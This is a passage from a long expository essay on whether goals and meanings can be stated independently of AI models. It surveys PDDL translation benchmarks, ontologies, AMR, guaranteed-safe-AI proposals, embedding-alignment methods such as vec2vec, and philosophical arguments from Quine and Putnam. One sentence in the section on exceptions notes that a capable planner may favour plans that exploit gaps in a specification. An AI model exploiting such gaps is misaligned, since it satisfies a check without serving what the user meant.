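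Five of the 126 different structures (such as "the player holds an object", with the object left open) accounted for almost half of all occurrences in the programs, but half of the 126 occurred only once. A small vocabulary therefore covers much of what the programs express, although new goals keep requiring additions to it. The games were also relatively easy to write as programs, because Davidson and colleagues left out descriptions that were unclear or needed too much subjective interpretation. They say it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program, and suggest that such a goal might correspond to a distribution over several programs. The checker would then produce several scores for the same behaviour.

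### From requests to formulas

Few people can write PDDL, so researchers have tried having language models translate ordinary requests into it. Early results were poor. On *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for this translation, 94.4 per cent of GPT-4o's outputs looked valid but only 24.8 per cent were correct. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 13,203 problems from the same benchmark, and the best model's output was equivalent to the reference for about 32 per cent of them.

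Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on about 60 Planetarium problems each. On the first attempt, with no worked example to copy, 93 and 97 per cent of their translations were equivalent to the reference. These were textbook domains, though, and the descriptions were already close in structure to PDDL. On problems that also involved time or quantities, at most a quarter of the translations matched the reference exactly. (This is a strict test, since a translation can differ from the reference and still be right.)

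Models can translate goals accurately even when the wording is more natural. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of their company. People who had never used PDDL wrote most of them. Half the goals were chosen because the available vocabulary could not express them, and the correct response to those was to say so. Six models from mid-2025 each responded correctly to between 92 and 96 per cent of the goals.

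A checker cannot catch every mistake in translation. Suppose a model turns "bring me a cup of tea" into has(user, cup) and drops the tea. A planner can then find a plan that passes the checker but brings the user an empty cup. Rosa and colleagues used a second language model to look for such mismatches, but its judgments matched their own on only 13 of 24 outputs. Someone who knows what the user meant still has to read the formula.

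In all these tests the models received a vocabulary that somebody else had written. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had to invent its own predicates, preconditions and effects from a plain-language description and the names of the possible actions. It could use tools that checked its syntax, ran a planner and gave feedback on the resulting plan. The plans worked in a simulator for 89.6 per cent of 106 problems, compared with 45.3 per cent for the better of two earlier translation methods.

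Laule and colleagues did not score the descriptions, because many different sets of predicates can be valid for the same task. Their system could choose its own parameters for each action, so they used another language model to convert the finished plans into the simulator's terms. Two systems could therefore both describe the kitchen correctly and still need a translator. A formal description is not necessary for acting well, since the same underlying model solved 74.5 per cent of the problems by writing plans directly, but it does give other people something they can inspect and reuse.

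### Vocabularies meant for everything

The kitchen example needs only five predicates. In 1984, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a much larger project to write down the everyday knowledge that people rarely state, such as that a cup has to be the right way up to hold tea. Staff entered most of it by hand in a logical language. They divided it into contexts called "microtheories". Statements have to be consistent within a microtheory but not across microtheories, so vampires can exist in the one for a novel but not in the one for biology.

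In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's history, *Cyc* (2025), puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cyc found commercial uses, but Lenat had hoped it would eventually contain enough knowledge to acquire the rest by reading, and Liu concludes that it never reached that point. Cyc's terms don't depend on any neural network, so it passes the test of independence in statement as easily as the kitchen example does. Its history is mainly evidence of how much labor and money full coverage requires.

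Upper ontologies take less work to build because they define only the most general kinds of thing and leave the details to specialists. Basic Formal Ontology, which became an international standard in 2021, has fewer than 40 classes. Its main division is between continuants, such as a cup, which persist through time, and occurrents, such as pouring, which unfold in time. A hospital and a laboratory that both file their terms under these classes should find it easier to combine their data.

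Even such a small vocabulary is hard to apply consistently. Stevens, Lord and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring expert performance at manually classifying domain entities under upper ontology classes*, asked eight experts in Basic Formal Ontology to classify 46 familiar things from the domain of travel. On average, the experts agreed with a reference panel only 51 per cent of the time. Their agreement with one another was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since they were specialists classifying everyday concepts, the difficulty probably lies in the classes, which are abstract enough to allow several defensible readings.

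A third approach, from linguistics, encodes one sentence at a time. In Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a sentence becomes a graph. "The user wants the robot to pour tea" has a node for wanting, linked to the user and to a node for pouring, which is linked to the robot and the tea. Different wordings of the same content are supposed to give the same graph. *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking* (Banarescu et al., 2013) reports that an annotator took seven to ten minutes to encode a full sentence. When two newly trained annotators encoded the same sentences from the web, their graphs overlapped at 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Experienced annotators scored about 0.8 against a version they had agreed on together. The 2020 release of the English AMR collection has 59,255 sentences.

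AMR leaves out tense, so "the robot poured the tea" and "the robot will pour the tea" get the same graph. This is a serious gap for stating goals, because the same graph could describe a finished action or one that is still wanted. AMR's designers also say that it is biased towards English and is not meant to be a common representation for all languages. *Not an Interlingua, But Close* (Xue et al., 2014) compared graphs for 100 English sentences with graphs for their Chinese and Czech translations, and found that the Chinese graphs matched the English ones more closely.

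Uniform Meaning Representation, a 2021 successor to Abstract Meaning Representation, adds time, degrees of certainty and links between sentences. Its first release covered six languages, including Navajo and Arapaho. Using it successfully in unrelated languages should make it less dependent on the features of any one language. These notations don't depend on an AI model, but they can still carry distinctions from the language their designers spoke.

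### World models kept outside the agent

Some researchers would go beyond checking agents against a description and have the agents work from it. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina (2026), in *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures*, propose this for organisations such as banks and hospitals. They define a world as

W = (E, R, S, A, T, C)

where E is a set of entities, R the relations between them, S the possible states, A the permitted actions, T the rule for how actions change states, and C the constraints on what may happen. This is roughly the kitchen description with rules of conduct added. Every agent, whether a person, a symbolic planner or a language model, reads the same explicit model and can change it only through actions that the model declares.

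In an organisation, part of the reference problem goes away because records partly determine the facts. An invoice counts as approved when someone with the authority enters the approval in the system, whereas recording that a cup is full of tea does not make it full. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina present their own platform, Ontobox, as proof that the design can be built. It shows that the design is feasible, but not that the agents interpret the entries in the same way.

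*From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (Osovsky, 2026) argues that the foundations of what a language model says should also lie outside the model. In Osovsky's view, pasting a description of an ontology into the model's input isn't enough, because there it is merely more text. He proposes five levels, in which people first construct a representation of the world of activity (work, production, institutions), then take from it a particular situation, a narrative description of that situation, the full sense of a message, and finally the text. Readers could work back from the text to the assumptions behind it and correct them. Osovsky draws on more than 350 group exercises in which participants drew schemes of the activities they were involved in. He leaves building large models of this kind to future research. Participants negotiate these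 representations, so the terms are independent of AI models, but they might not mean the same thing to people who did not take part.

The most ambitious version requires a proof that the AI meets its specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a system with three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification. These correspond to the effects, the goal and the checker in the kitchen example, although the model may be probabilistic and the proof may only bound the chance of harm. The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this idea. Its early grants went to researchers designing mathematical languages for such models and to teams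 looking for applications. This is still a long way from a proof about a robot in someone's kitchen, and any such proof would hold only as far as the model of the kitchen was accurate.

### Exceptions, predicates and shared terms

The model of the kitchen above is wrong in many ways. "Fill cup" does not require that the cup be clean, upright or free of cracks. The pot never runs out, since nothing removes contains(pot, tea). One could add all of this, but other conditions would still be missing, such as that there is no spider in the cup. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used the term "qualification problem" for the fact that no list of preconditions for a real action is ever complete. Effects raise a similar problem, because in this notation anything an action's effects do not mention stays the same. McCarthy's remedy was to let a system assume that nothing is abnormal unless it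 has information to the contrary. This shortens the rules, but someone still has to specify what counts as abnormal.

The description is incomplete, as the objection says, but its gaps don't make it depend on any model. If a rule about spiders is missing, it is missing for both the transformer and the symbolic planner. A plan that fails the check has something wrong with it by the description's own standard, but a plan that passes may still be bad in some way that nobody wrote down. A capable planner searching for the most efficient plan might even favor plans that exploit the gaps.

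A second objection is that the choice of predicates already reflects a view of the world. In the kitchen, contains(cup, tea) is either true or false, so a cup with a single drop counts as a cup of tea, and the vocabulary has no way to express that the tea is too weak. Balyo and colleagues list the lack of a matching predicate among the reasons a goal may be impossible to express. Laule and colleagues withheld their predicates partly because, following earlier researchers, they think expert hints bias how a system interprets an ambiguous description. The view comes from the people who wrote the vocabulary, not from a model, so the objection counts against any claim that the predicates are neutral between people, but not against the claim that they are independent of models.

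The third objection, which is more serious, is that two parties can adopt the same ontology, accept every statement in it, and still mean different things. *Coordination, Semantics and Ontologies*, by Zaccarini and Masolo, distinguishes the logical meaning of a theory, which its axioms constrain, from its meaning in the world, which depends on how people use it. Suppose two robots share every rule about tea, but only one counts peppermint infusions as tea. Both pass every logical test, and the difference appears only in use, such as when a guest asks for tea and objects to being served peppermint. Axioms also allow much stranger interpretations than this. The paper concludes that users have to negotiate and calibrate their meanings, and that assuming they agree because they share an ontology can lead to serious mistakes.

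They also argue that coordination may not need a shared ontology at all. Suppose one person says "Zeus is in bad mood" whenever it is about to rain. A second person, who believes the world is a computer simulation, can learn to take an umbrella without believing in Zeus. The example is convincing for prediction, but the second person has learned only to predict rain from what the first says. To ask for something new, people need terms that both can combine in new ways. For example, someone who has only ever ordered tea might ask for it in a glass.

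The best reply to all three objections is to describe only a limited domain. Balyo and colleagues work on video game testing, where one model of a game's rules can serve hundreds of tests and the starting state comes straight from the game. The game's code defines what "the player has the key" means, and the list of exceptions is finite. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina require similar limits for their approach: entities must be explicit and stable, rules must govern actions, the state must be open to inspection, new concepts must arrive slowly, and the difficulty must lie more in deliberation than in perception. These conditions allow for companies and games but rule out robots in unfamiliar spaces.

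A works canteen with forty identical cups and a written menu might qualify. Its staff could decide what counts as tea, test the robot on doubtful cases, and add a rule whenever something went wrong. The resulting description would be independent of AI models in statement and reference, and in use as far as the robot's behaviour is concerned, but it would cover only that canteen. Combining it with a hospital's description requires classes general enough to cover both, and the ontology experts matched the panel only about half the time when applying such classes.

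## Coordinates recovered from what models share

Under the second view, researchers look for common coordinates inside trained models, hoping that agreement between models would reduce the need to argue over classes and predicates. A model trained on enough text has to handle weak tea, chipped cups and spiders, whether or not anyone has written predicates for them. If separately trained models draw these distinctions in much the same way and differ only in their internal numbering, researchers could remove the numbering and keep the structure the models share.

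The main attraction of coordinates recovered from what models share is that nobody would have designed them. The axes that psychologists fitted to odd-one-out choices varied with the pictures and the task. A structure found in every capable model, whatever its design and training data, would be harder to dismiss as the product of one experiment.

### Why capable models might converge

Minyoung Huh and colleagues stated the best-known version of this hope in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They propose that neural networks with different objectives, training data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, a photograph of a kettle and the word "kettle" are both shadows, and a network that learned enough from either kind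 of data would represent the reality behind both.

By convergence they mean that models agree on which things are alike, and how much, rather than on the numbers in their vectors.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this, one of which is the number of tasks a model has to perform. A network that only has to tell cups from kettles can rely on colour, size, shape or even the background of the photograph. Each further task, such as judging which objects hold liquid or break when dropped, rules out some of these shortcuts. Fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for one, so general-purpose models have fewer ways to differ.

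Another reason is capacity. If there is a best representation, two small networks may be unable to express it and may settle on different approximations. Larger networks can get closer to it, and therefore closer to each other.

The third is a bias towards simplicity. Huh and colleagues argue that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks. Large networks can fit the same data in many complicated ways, which could make them differ more, but on this account most of those ways never occur.

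They also suggest what the networks might be converging on. In contrastive training, a network learns to tell pairs of things that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. In an idealised world, the dot product of two items' vectors then approaches a constant plus a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Suppose that in a kitchen a cup is in view 10 per cent of the time, a kettle 5 per cent, and both together 4 per cent. If they appeared independently, both would be in view 0.5 per cent of the time, so the ratio of the actual rate to the chance rate is 8, and its natural logarithm is about 2.1. That number is a property of the kitchen and is defined without reference to any network. If photographs and words both recorded the kitchen without loss, a network trained on either would learn the same table of dot products.

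Photographs and words lose different information, which limits the derivation. A photograph of a cup doesn't show who owns it, and a description seldom gives the exact shade of its glaze. Huh and colleagues accept this and expect full convergence only where the inputs carry the same information. The other arguments have conditions too. Training on more tasks removes only the differences that affect some task, and greater capacity brings networks together only if there is one best representation to approach. Together, the arguments make convergence plausible, but its extent has to be measured. One indirect test is to assume that models agree and try to build something that works only if they do.

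### Describing an item by its anchors

Luca Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues published such a method, relative representations, in 2023, and Maiorca's thesis, defended in January 2026, develops it further. It replaces an item's own coordinates with its similarity to each of a fixed list of anchors. The measure of similarity is usually the cosine, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For an item x and anchors a₁ to a_K, the new code is

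r(x) = [cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_K)], where cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|)

If two anchors are at (1, 0) and (0, 2) and an item is at (3, 4), the item's length is 5. Its dot product with the first anchor is 3, and dividing by the two lengths gives 3/(5 × 1) = 0.6. Its dot product with the second is 8, and 8/(5 × 2) = 0.8. The item's code is (0.6, 0.8).

Rotating the plane by 90 degrees moves the anchors to (0, 1) and (−2, 0) and the item to (−4, 3). Both of the item's coordinates change, but the lengths and dot products do not, so the code is still (0.6, 0.8). Stretching the first axis of the original plane threefold does change the code. The anchors move to (3, 0) and (0, 2) and the item to (9, 4), which makes the code about (0.91, 0.41). The item now points more towards the first anchor than the second, the reverse of its original direction.

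Another option is to use the plain distance to each anchor, which survives a different set of changes:

| Change to the whole plane | Code from cosines | Code from distances |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.60, 0.80) | (4.47, 3.61) |
| Turned 90° | (0.60, 0.80) | (4.47, 3.61) |
| Doubled in size | (0.60, 0.80) | (8.94, 7.21) |
| Shifted by (1, 1) | (0.91, 0.94) | (4.47, 3.61) |
| First axis tripled | (0.91, 0.41) | (7.21, 9.22) |

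Maiorca calls such codes "semantic coordinates" and describes them as independent of the frame that training happened to produce. The table shows when this is true. The method's core assumption is that chance events in training only rotate, reflect or rescale the space, in which case cosine codes agree between two models. Many networks also centre their vectors, which removes shifts. In comparisons of pretrained image networks, no single kind of change explained all the differences. One remedy is to combine codes computed from different measures, although the combination can do worse than a single measure when the networks have different designs.

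The assumption holds fairly well for words. Maiorca reports a test on Word2Vec and FastText, two collections of English word vectors trained on different text. The test used 20,000 words that appear in both, with 300 of them picked at random as anchors. In the original coordinates, the ten nearest neighbours of a word's vector were completely different in the two collections. With relative codes, the neighbours overlapped by 34 to 39 per cent, and the closest match to a word's code was usually the code of the same word. The codes are therefore similar enough across the two collections to identify a word, but much less consistent about which other words are closest to it.

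The conversion also loses information. Cosines ignore length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) get the same code. Maiorca compared the similarities between words within each collection before and after the conversion. They correlated at 0.79 for FastText and 0.78 for Word2Vec, where 1 would mean that the code had kept all the similarities. Using too few anchors loses more information. With a single anchor at (1, 0), for example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) would also get the same code.

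The method needs only one conversion per model, so ten models need ten conversions, whereas translating directly between every pair would take 45 mappings. But the codes are not in any model's own format, so a model's later layers cannot use them unless trained on them.

### What stitching can prove

Researchers test whether two networks are compatible by joining the early layers of one to the late layers of the other, a method called model stitching. In the original 2015 version, they trained a small layer to connect the two parts. Later studies found that a single linear or affine layer was often enough when the two networks had the same design. With relative codes, researchers can leave out the connecting layer, and they have stitched systems ranging from image classifiers to reinforcement-learning agents this way.

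Maiorca describes a test on Amazon reviews in four languages. A separate pretrained network encoded the reviews in each language, and a classifier learned to tell good ratings from bad using only the English reviews. The researchers then tested it on encoded reviews in the other languages. They used either English reviews with machine translations or matching sentences from Wikipedia as anchors. The scores below are out of 100 and are lowered by both missed cases and false alarms.

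| Language of the reviews | Original coordinates | Relative codes, translated reviews as anchors | Relative codes, Wikipedia sentences as anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

With the original coordinates, the stitched systems performed at about chance level. With relative codes, a classifier that had never processed a Spanish review did nearly as well on Spanish as on English, though results for Japanese were much worse. In another test, systems stitched together from different kinds of English-language networks scored 12 to 17 points below the intact ones on each of four classification tasks.

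The gap can be much wider when the task requires finer distinctions. One image classifier scored 91.9 on 20 broad categories with the encoder it was trained with, and between 76.8 and 84.3 with three others. On the thousand categories of ImageNet, the same kind of classifier scored 78.9 with its own encoder and between 30.8 and 48.3 with the others. The networks' representations seem to match much better on broad groupings than on fine ones, though the number of anchors may also have affected the scores.

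A stitched system can score perfectly even when its two networks represent different things. Suppose network A tells cups from kettles by their shape, while network B uses the background, because in the pictures kettles stand on hobs and cups on tables. Each network puts cups in one region of its space and kettles in another. A trained connecting layer only has to map A's two regions onto B's for the stitched system to label the pictures correctly. A perfect score therefore shows only that A contains the information the task needs, in a form the connecting layer can use.

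Leaving out the connecting layer makes the test stricter, because nothing is left to adjust. But people still choose the anchors, and for classification Maiorca advises taking some from every category, so the anchors already reflect the categories the system must recognise. A failure is also ambiguous, since the networks' representations may differ or the anchors may be too few or badly chosen.

All of this assumes that the two models have learned about overlapping subjects. Maiorca acknowledges that the thesis proves no conditions under which the method must work, and that the only way to find out whether two given models are similar enough is to try it. A model trained on tea reviews and one trained on weather maps would both produce a code for every anchor, and no one could tell from the codes alone that comparing them was pointless.

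### Translation without paired examples

Relative codes need anchors, but Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to do without them in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They worked with text embeddings, in which a model turns a whole passage into a single vector. They were motivated partly by security, and wanted to know whether someone who steals a database of vectors from an unknown model could find out what the documents contained.

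Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator on two piles of vectors, one from each model, with no passage common to both. Each model has an input adapter (A₁ or A₂), a small network that converts its vectors into a shared space. A backbone T, which both models use, processes them there, and an output adapter (B₁ or B₂) converts them into one model's format. Translating from model 1 to model 2, and returning a vector to the model it came from, are then

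F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁ and R₁ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₁

where the steps run from right to left. Without paired passages, no one can tell the translator what the right answer was, so training relies on four indirect penalties:

- The adversarial loss uses extra networks that learn to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and penalises the translator when they succeed. It applies in the shared space as well as to the final output.
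- The reconstruction loss penalises any change to a vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model.
- The cycle-consistency loss does the same for a vector that goes to the other model's space and back.
- The vector space preservation loss penalises changes in how similar the vectors in a batch are to one another.

A translator trained without the preservation loss could send every passage about tea to the place for football and every passage about football to the place for tea. If the two topics were equally common, the output might look genuine, and swapping twice would restore the original, so the cycle-consistency loss would not penalise the swap. The preservation loss would, because tea is closer to cake than football is, and the swap would disturb that pattern of similarities. In one pair of models, removing any one of the cycle-consistency loss, the preservation loss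 or the adversarial loss in the shared space cut the share of correct matches from 91 per cent to zero.

Jha and colleagues trained their translation method on a million passages per model from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They translated new passages from one model's space into another's and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates there was the right one. Across the 20 directions of translation between five text models, it was right between 82 and 100 per cent of the time.

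Six of those directions provide little evidence, because the original vectors found the right passage at least 99 per cent of the time without translation. The models involved are all built on an earlier network called BERT, so they were hardly independent. The other 14 directions provide much better evidence, because vec2vec scored between 82 and 100 per cent where the untranslated vectors did no better than guessing.

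Results varied far more on clinical notes, which were not in the translators' training data. Some pairs of models stayed at 100 per cent, but GTR and E5 fell to 1 per cent in both directions. Even for that pair, the right note ranked between about 1,000th and 1,400th on average, compared with about 4,096th for guessing, so translation preserved some information. Between E5 and GTE, both built on BERT, matching untranslated vectors found the right note 98 per cent of the time, but matching translated ones found it only 54 to 60 per cent of the time. The two models still represented clinical notes similarly, and the translator introduced the errors. Low scores on unfamiliar text therefore do not show that models represent it differently.

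Training was also unreliable, as adversarial training often is. In the time allowed, 14 of 15 runs on a pair of related models reached 80 per cent accuracy, but only 3 of 15 did for unrelated models. Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs, but someone with no paired passages to check accuracy against would need another way to recognise a good run.

The two sets of vectors were unpaired, meaning they had no passages in common, but they came from the same collection and had the same mix of topics. If one set had come mostly from recipes and the other mostly from match reports, making the translated vectors resemble the genuine ones could have aligned vectors with unrelated meanings.

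Jha and colleagues present their results as support for a "Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that networks converge so closely that a translation between them can be learned without any pairs, but it applies only to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of input. It is therefore a stronger claim than Huh's hypothesis, but it covers fewer networks. Translating text to and from the space of CLIP, the image-and-caption network, gave between 0 and 72 per cent correct matches.

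### A rotation found from clusters

The translator in vec2vec is flexible enough to distort one space to fit another, so its success does not show how much geometry the models already share. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) instead uses a linear map that stays close to a rotation and so barely changes the shape of a space.

The method makes its own anchors. It sorts each model's vectors into 20 clusters and tabulates how similar the clusters' centres are. Suppose the first model has clusters for recipes, kitchenware and football, with similarities of 0.8 between recipes and kitchenware, 0.2 between kitchenware and football, and 0.1 between recipes and football. The second model has three unlabelled clusters, p, q and r, with similarities of 0.78 for p and r, 0.18 for p and q, and 0.11 for q and r. The best match identifies p as kitchenware, q as football and r as recipes, without anyone reading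 the text. If kitchenware and recipes had been equally similar to football, the method could not have used the tables to tell them apart.

With real data such matches are often wrong, so Dar repeats the clustering and matching 30 times and pools the results. The matched cluster centres act as anchors for relative codes. Dar uses these codes to pair each vector from one model with the average of its 50 nearest counterparts from the other, and a standard calculation finds the rotation that best fits these rough pairs. Repeating the last step with better pairs each time refines the rotation.

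On the same five models and held-out passages from Natural Questions, the rotation found the right passage 96 to 100 per cent of the time. Finding the rotation took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and about 50,000 passages, whereas vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics processor and two million passages. The rotation also worked for GTR and E5, one of the hardest pairs for vec2vec. GTR and GTE needed 30 clusters, and some runs on that pair still reached only about 90 per cent.

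This is better evidence for a shared metric geometry than vec2vec's own results, but the agreement is still approximate. After the rotation, the right passage is nearer to the translated vector than 8,191 others are, but the average cosine between a translated vector and its true counterpart was between 0.49 and 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. Dar points out that subtracting the average vector beforehand lowers this figure.

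### The same test on brain recordings

The method has since worked on human brain activity. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) used recordings from eight volunteers, who each looked at up to 10,000 photographs while a scanner measured changes in blood flow in their brains. Most of the photographs were different for each person. The researchers trained an encoder for each volunteer that gave similar vectors to repeated viewings of the same picture. They then applied Dar's method to find rotations between volunteers, using no picture that more than one of them had seen.

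The test used 515 pictures that everyone had seen. When one person's response to a picture was rotated into another person's space, the nearest response there was to the same picture 78 per cent of the time on average. Guessing would be right 0.2 per cent of the time, and the best method trained on shared pictures reached 88.6 per cent.

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also found a way to tell good runs from bad ones without knowing the answers. They computed ten candidate rotations for each pair of people and kept those that were consistent across people, meaning that going from one person to a second and then to a third gave nearly the same result as going directly from the first to the third. They then combined the pairwise rotations into one per person, each mapping into the same shared space, which reduced the number of rotations from 56 to eight. Accuracy rose to 82 per cent.

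A shared space for human responses, computed without any AI model's representation of the pictures, is close to what proponents of the first view wanted and what the second view predicts. However, the eight encoders had the same design and training objective, which may account for some of the agreement. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also did not directly test whether the rotations preserve distances between the volunteers' responses. The recordings were made only while people viewed everyday photographs, so they could show that two people respond alike to a picture of a teacup, but not whether they agree on what counts as a proper cup of tea.

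Artificial networks matched the volunteers less well. The researchers mapped the final-layer vectors of four networks into each person's space, this time using paired pictures to learn the map. A map restricted to rotation and changes in the number of dimensions found the right picture at most 29 per cent of the time, and a more flexible linear map 51 per cent. The networks contain much of the relevant information, but it is arranged noticeably differently from the volunteers'.

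### What the recovered coordinates depend on

Relative codes come closest to an external description. Each axis stands for an anchor, such as a particular photograph of a kettle, so the axes can be defined without mentioning a model. But an item's position along those axes still depends on the model, because it is calculated from the cosine similarities between the model's own representations of the item and the anchors. If one model puts an item at (0.6, 0.8) and another at (0.91, 0.41), the scheme provides no way to decide which is right.

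The coordinates are also only partly independent of a model's representations when they are used. They require no learned mapping, but someone has to run the anchors through each new model and record its internal vectors. This can't be done with a symbolic planner, which has no such vectors.

Choosing anchors also requires a person to decide what corresponds to what, and Maiorca stresses that this decision is not neutral. Pairing photographs with captions helps someone search for pictures by description, while pairing photographs of houses with the same houses in the style of Van Gogh helps someone change a picture's style. Neither set of pairs works for the other purpose. Even translating a word can require a choice. Japanese has one everyday word for tea that usually suggests green tea and another for black tea, so whoever pairs English "tea" with one of them makes a choice that the models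 do not determine.

Vec2vec and the linear method avoid that decision, but they require a new map for each pair of spaces, so neither can be used independently of particular models. The shared space in vec2vec doesn't provide universal coordinates either, because its axes can rotate as freely as those of Osgood's factors, with the output adapters undoing the rotation. Its coordinates are therefore as arbitrary as those of any one model. If anything in the shared space is independent of the models, it is the pattern of similarities, which might, as Huh and colleagues propose, follow from how often things occur together in the world.

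That pattern doesn't indicate what any vector means. A rotation can match a vector in one space to a vector in another without showing that either has to do with tea. The thief with the stolen database can read it only by translating the vectors into the space of a second model that the thief can run on text of their choice.

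## The argument that structure alone cannot fix meaning

On the third view, everyone who looks inside a model is in the thief's position, and nobody can write one description that works for all models regardless of who interprets it. Philosophers developed the main arguments for this view while thinking about languages and scientific theories, decades before anyone compared two trained networks.

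### Translation, structure and permutation

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" would fit equally well, because whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but only after working out which expression means "same". Someone who prefers parts can translate that expression as "belongs to the same rabbit as". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers would ever say or do and still conflict, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

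A household robot whose "cup" stood for undetached cup parts would bring the same object to the table as one whose "cup" stood for cups. Quine also applied the argument to neighbours who share a language, and held that people stop asking what words refer to by taking their own language at face value. The meaning of plain English therefore depends on an interpreter too, so the argument is as much a problem for coordinates built from human judgements as for those recovered from models.

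The mathematician Max Newman made a different objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had claimed that from physics we can learn only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, meaning the pattern in which some relation links things, whatever that relation is. Suppose we know only that some relation links one thing to two others. In logic any set of pairs counts as a relation, so given a spoon, a spider and a doorbell, the pairs (spoon, spider) and (spoon, doorbell) already form a relation with that pattern. We could do the same with any three things, so we know only that there are at least three. To say more, we have to name the relation, and then our knowledge is no longer purely structural.

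The same argument applies to the claim that a model's vectors have the same structure as a kitchen. If the kitchen contains enough objects, some relation among them will match the structure of the vectors exactly. Huh and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying a relation, how often things occur together. But to measure how often cups appear with kettles, someone has to decide what counts as a cup.

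Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that fixing the truth value of every sentence would not settle what the words refer to. For example, a kitchen might contain only a cup, a mug and a kettle. The cup holds tea, the cup and kettle are hot, and the cup is beside the kettle. A second interpretation could shift every reference from the cup to the mug, from the mug to the kettle and from the kettle to the cup.

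| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the cup" | cup | mug |
| "the mug" | mug | kettle |
| "the kettle" | kettle | cup |
| "holds tea" | true of the cup | true of the mug |
| "is hot" | true of the cup and the kettle | true of the mug and the cup |
| "is beside" | cup beside kettle | mug beside cup |

"The cup holds tea" is true either way. "The mug is hot" is false either way, since "the mug" now refers to the kettle, and the permuted "is hot" is true only of the mug and the cup. In general, if π is the permutation, a name for x now refers to π(x), and a predicate that was true of x is now true of π(x). The two changes cancel out in simple sentences, and so also in sentences built from them with "not", "and" or "every". We can make the same shift for every way the kitchen might have been, so asking what the speaker would say in other circumstances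 doesn't settle what the words refer to either.

Applied to a model, this changes what the numbers stand for without changing the numbers themselves, which is almost the reverse of a rotation. The vectors, distances and outputs are the same under both interpretations, so we can't distinguish the interpretations by measuring the model's internals or by comparing them with another model's.

### Positions in two networks

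The philosopher Paul Churchland brought the question to neural networks by proposing that meaning is position in a network's state space. This space has one axis per neuron, and the network's state at any moment is a point in it. In his account, a concept is a region with a prototype at its centre (Bickle, Mandik and Landreth 2019, *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*), and concepts that lie close together are similar in meaning.

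In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked how meanings, if they are positions in a space, could be compared between two people or two networks. Positions are comparable only within a single space, and they argued that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing. The account would then rely on the notion of sameness of meaning that it was supposed to replace.

In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998; longer version 2000), Laakso and Cottrell replied that the dimensions don't matter. They proposed that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points in their own space. They tested this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple.

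Laakso and Cottrell gave the samples to networks in four forms, and compared networks that received different forms to species with different senses. Three forms encoded 12 readings of the light at different wavelengths, as decimals, binary digits or patterns of bumps. The fourth was only the sample's serial number, which still carried some information because the list was in order of colour. They trained five networks on each form, starting from different random settings. They then measured the distance between each pair of samples in each network's middle layer, and correlated one network's list of distances with another's.

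Networks with the same form of input correlated above 0.87, and networks trained on different encodings of the light readings correlated above 0.8. Two of those encodings were nearly identical as raw input, but the binary one correlated with the others at only about 0.6, so the agreement between networks trained on it and the rest is stronger evidence. In a second experiment, the middle layer had between three and ten neurons, and networks with the same input correlated at 0.93 on average, whatever their size. But networks trained on light readings correlated at only about 0.3 with networks trained on serial numbers, which Laakso and Cottrell thought was most likely due to shorter training.

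This answers the narrow question, because one can compare a space of three dimensions with a space of ten without knowing what any neuron stands for. It is weaker evidence that networks reach the same meanings independently, because they all learned the same five labels, and that alone would push samples of one colour together.

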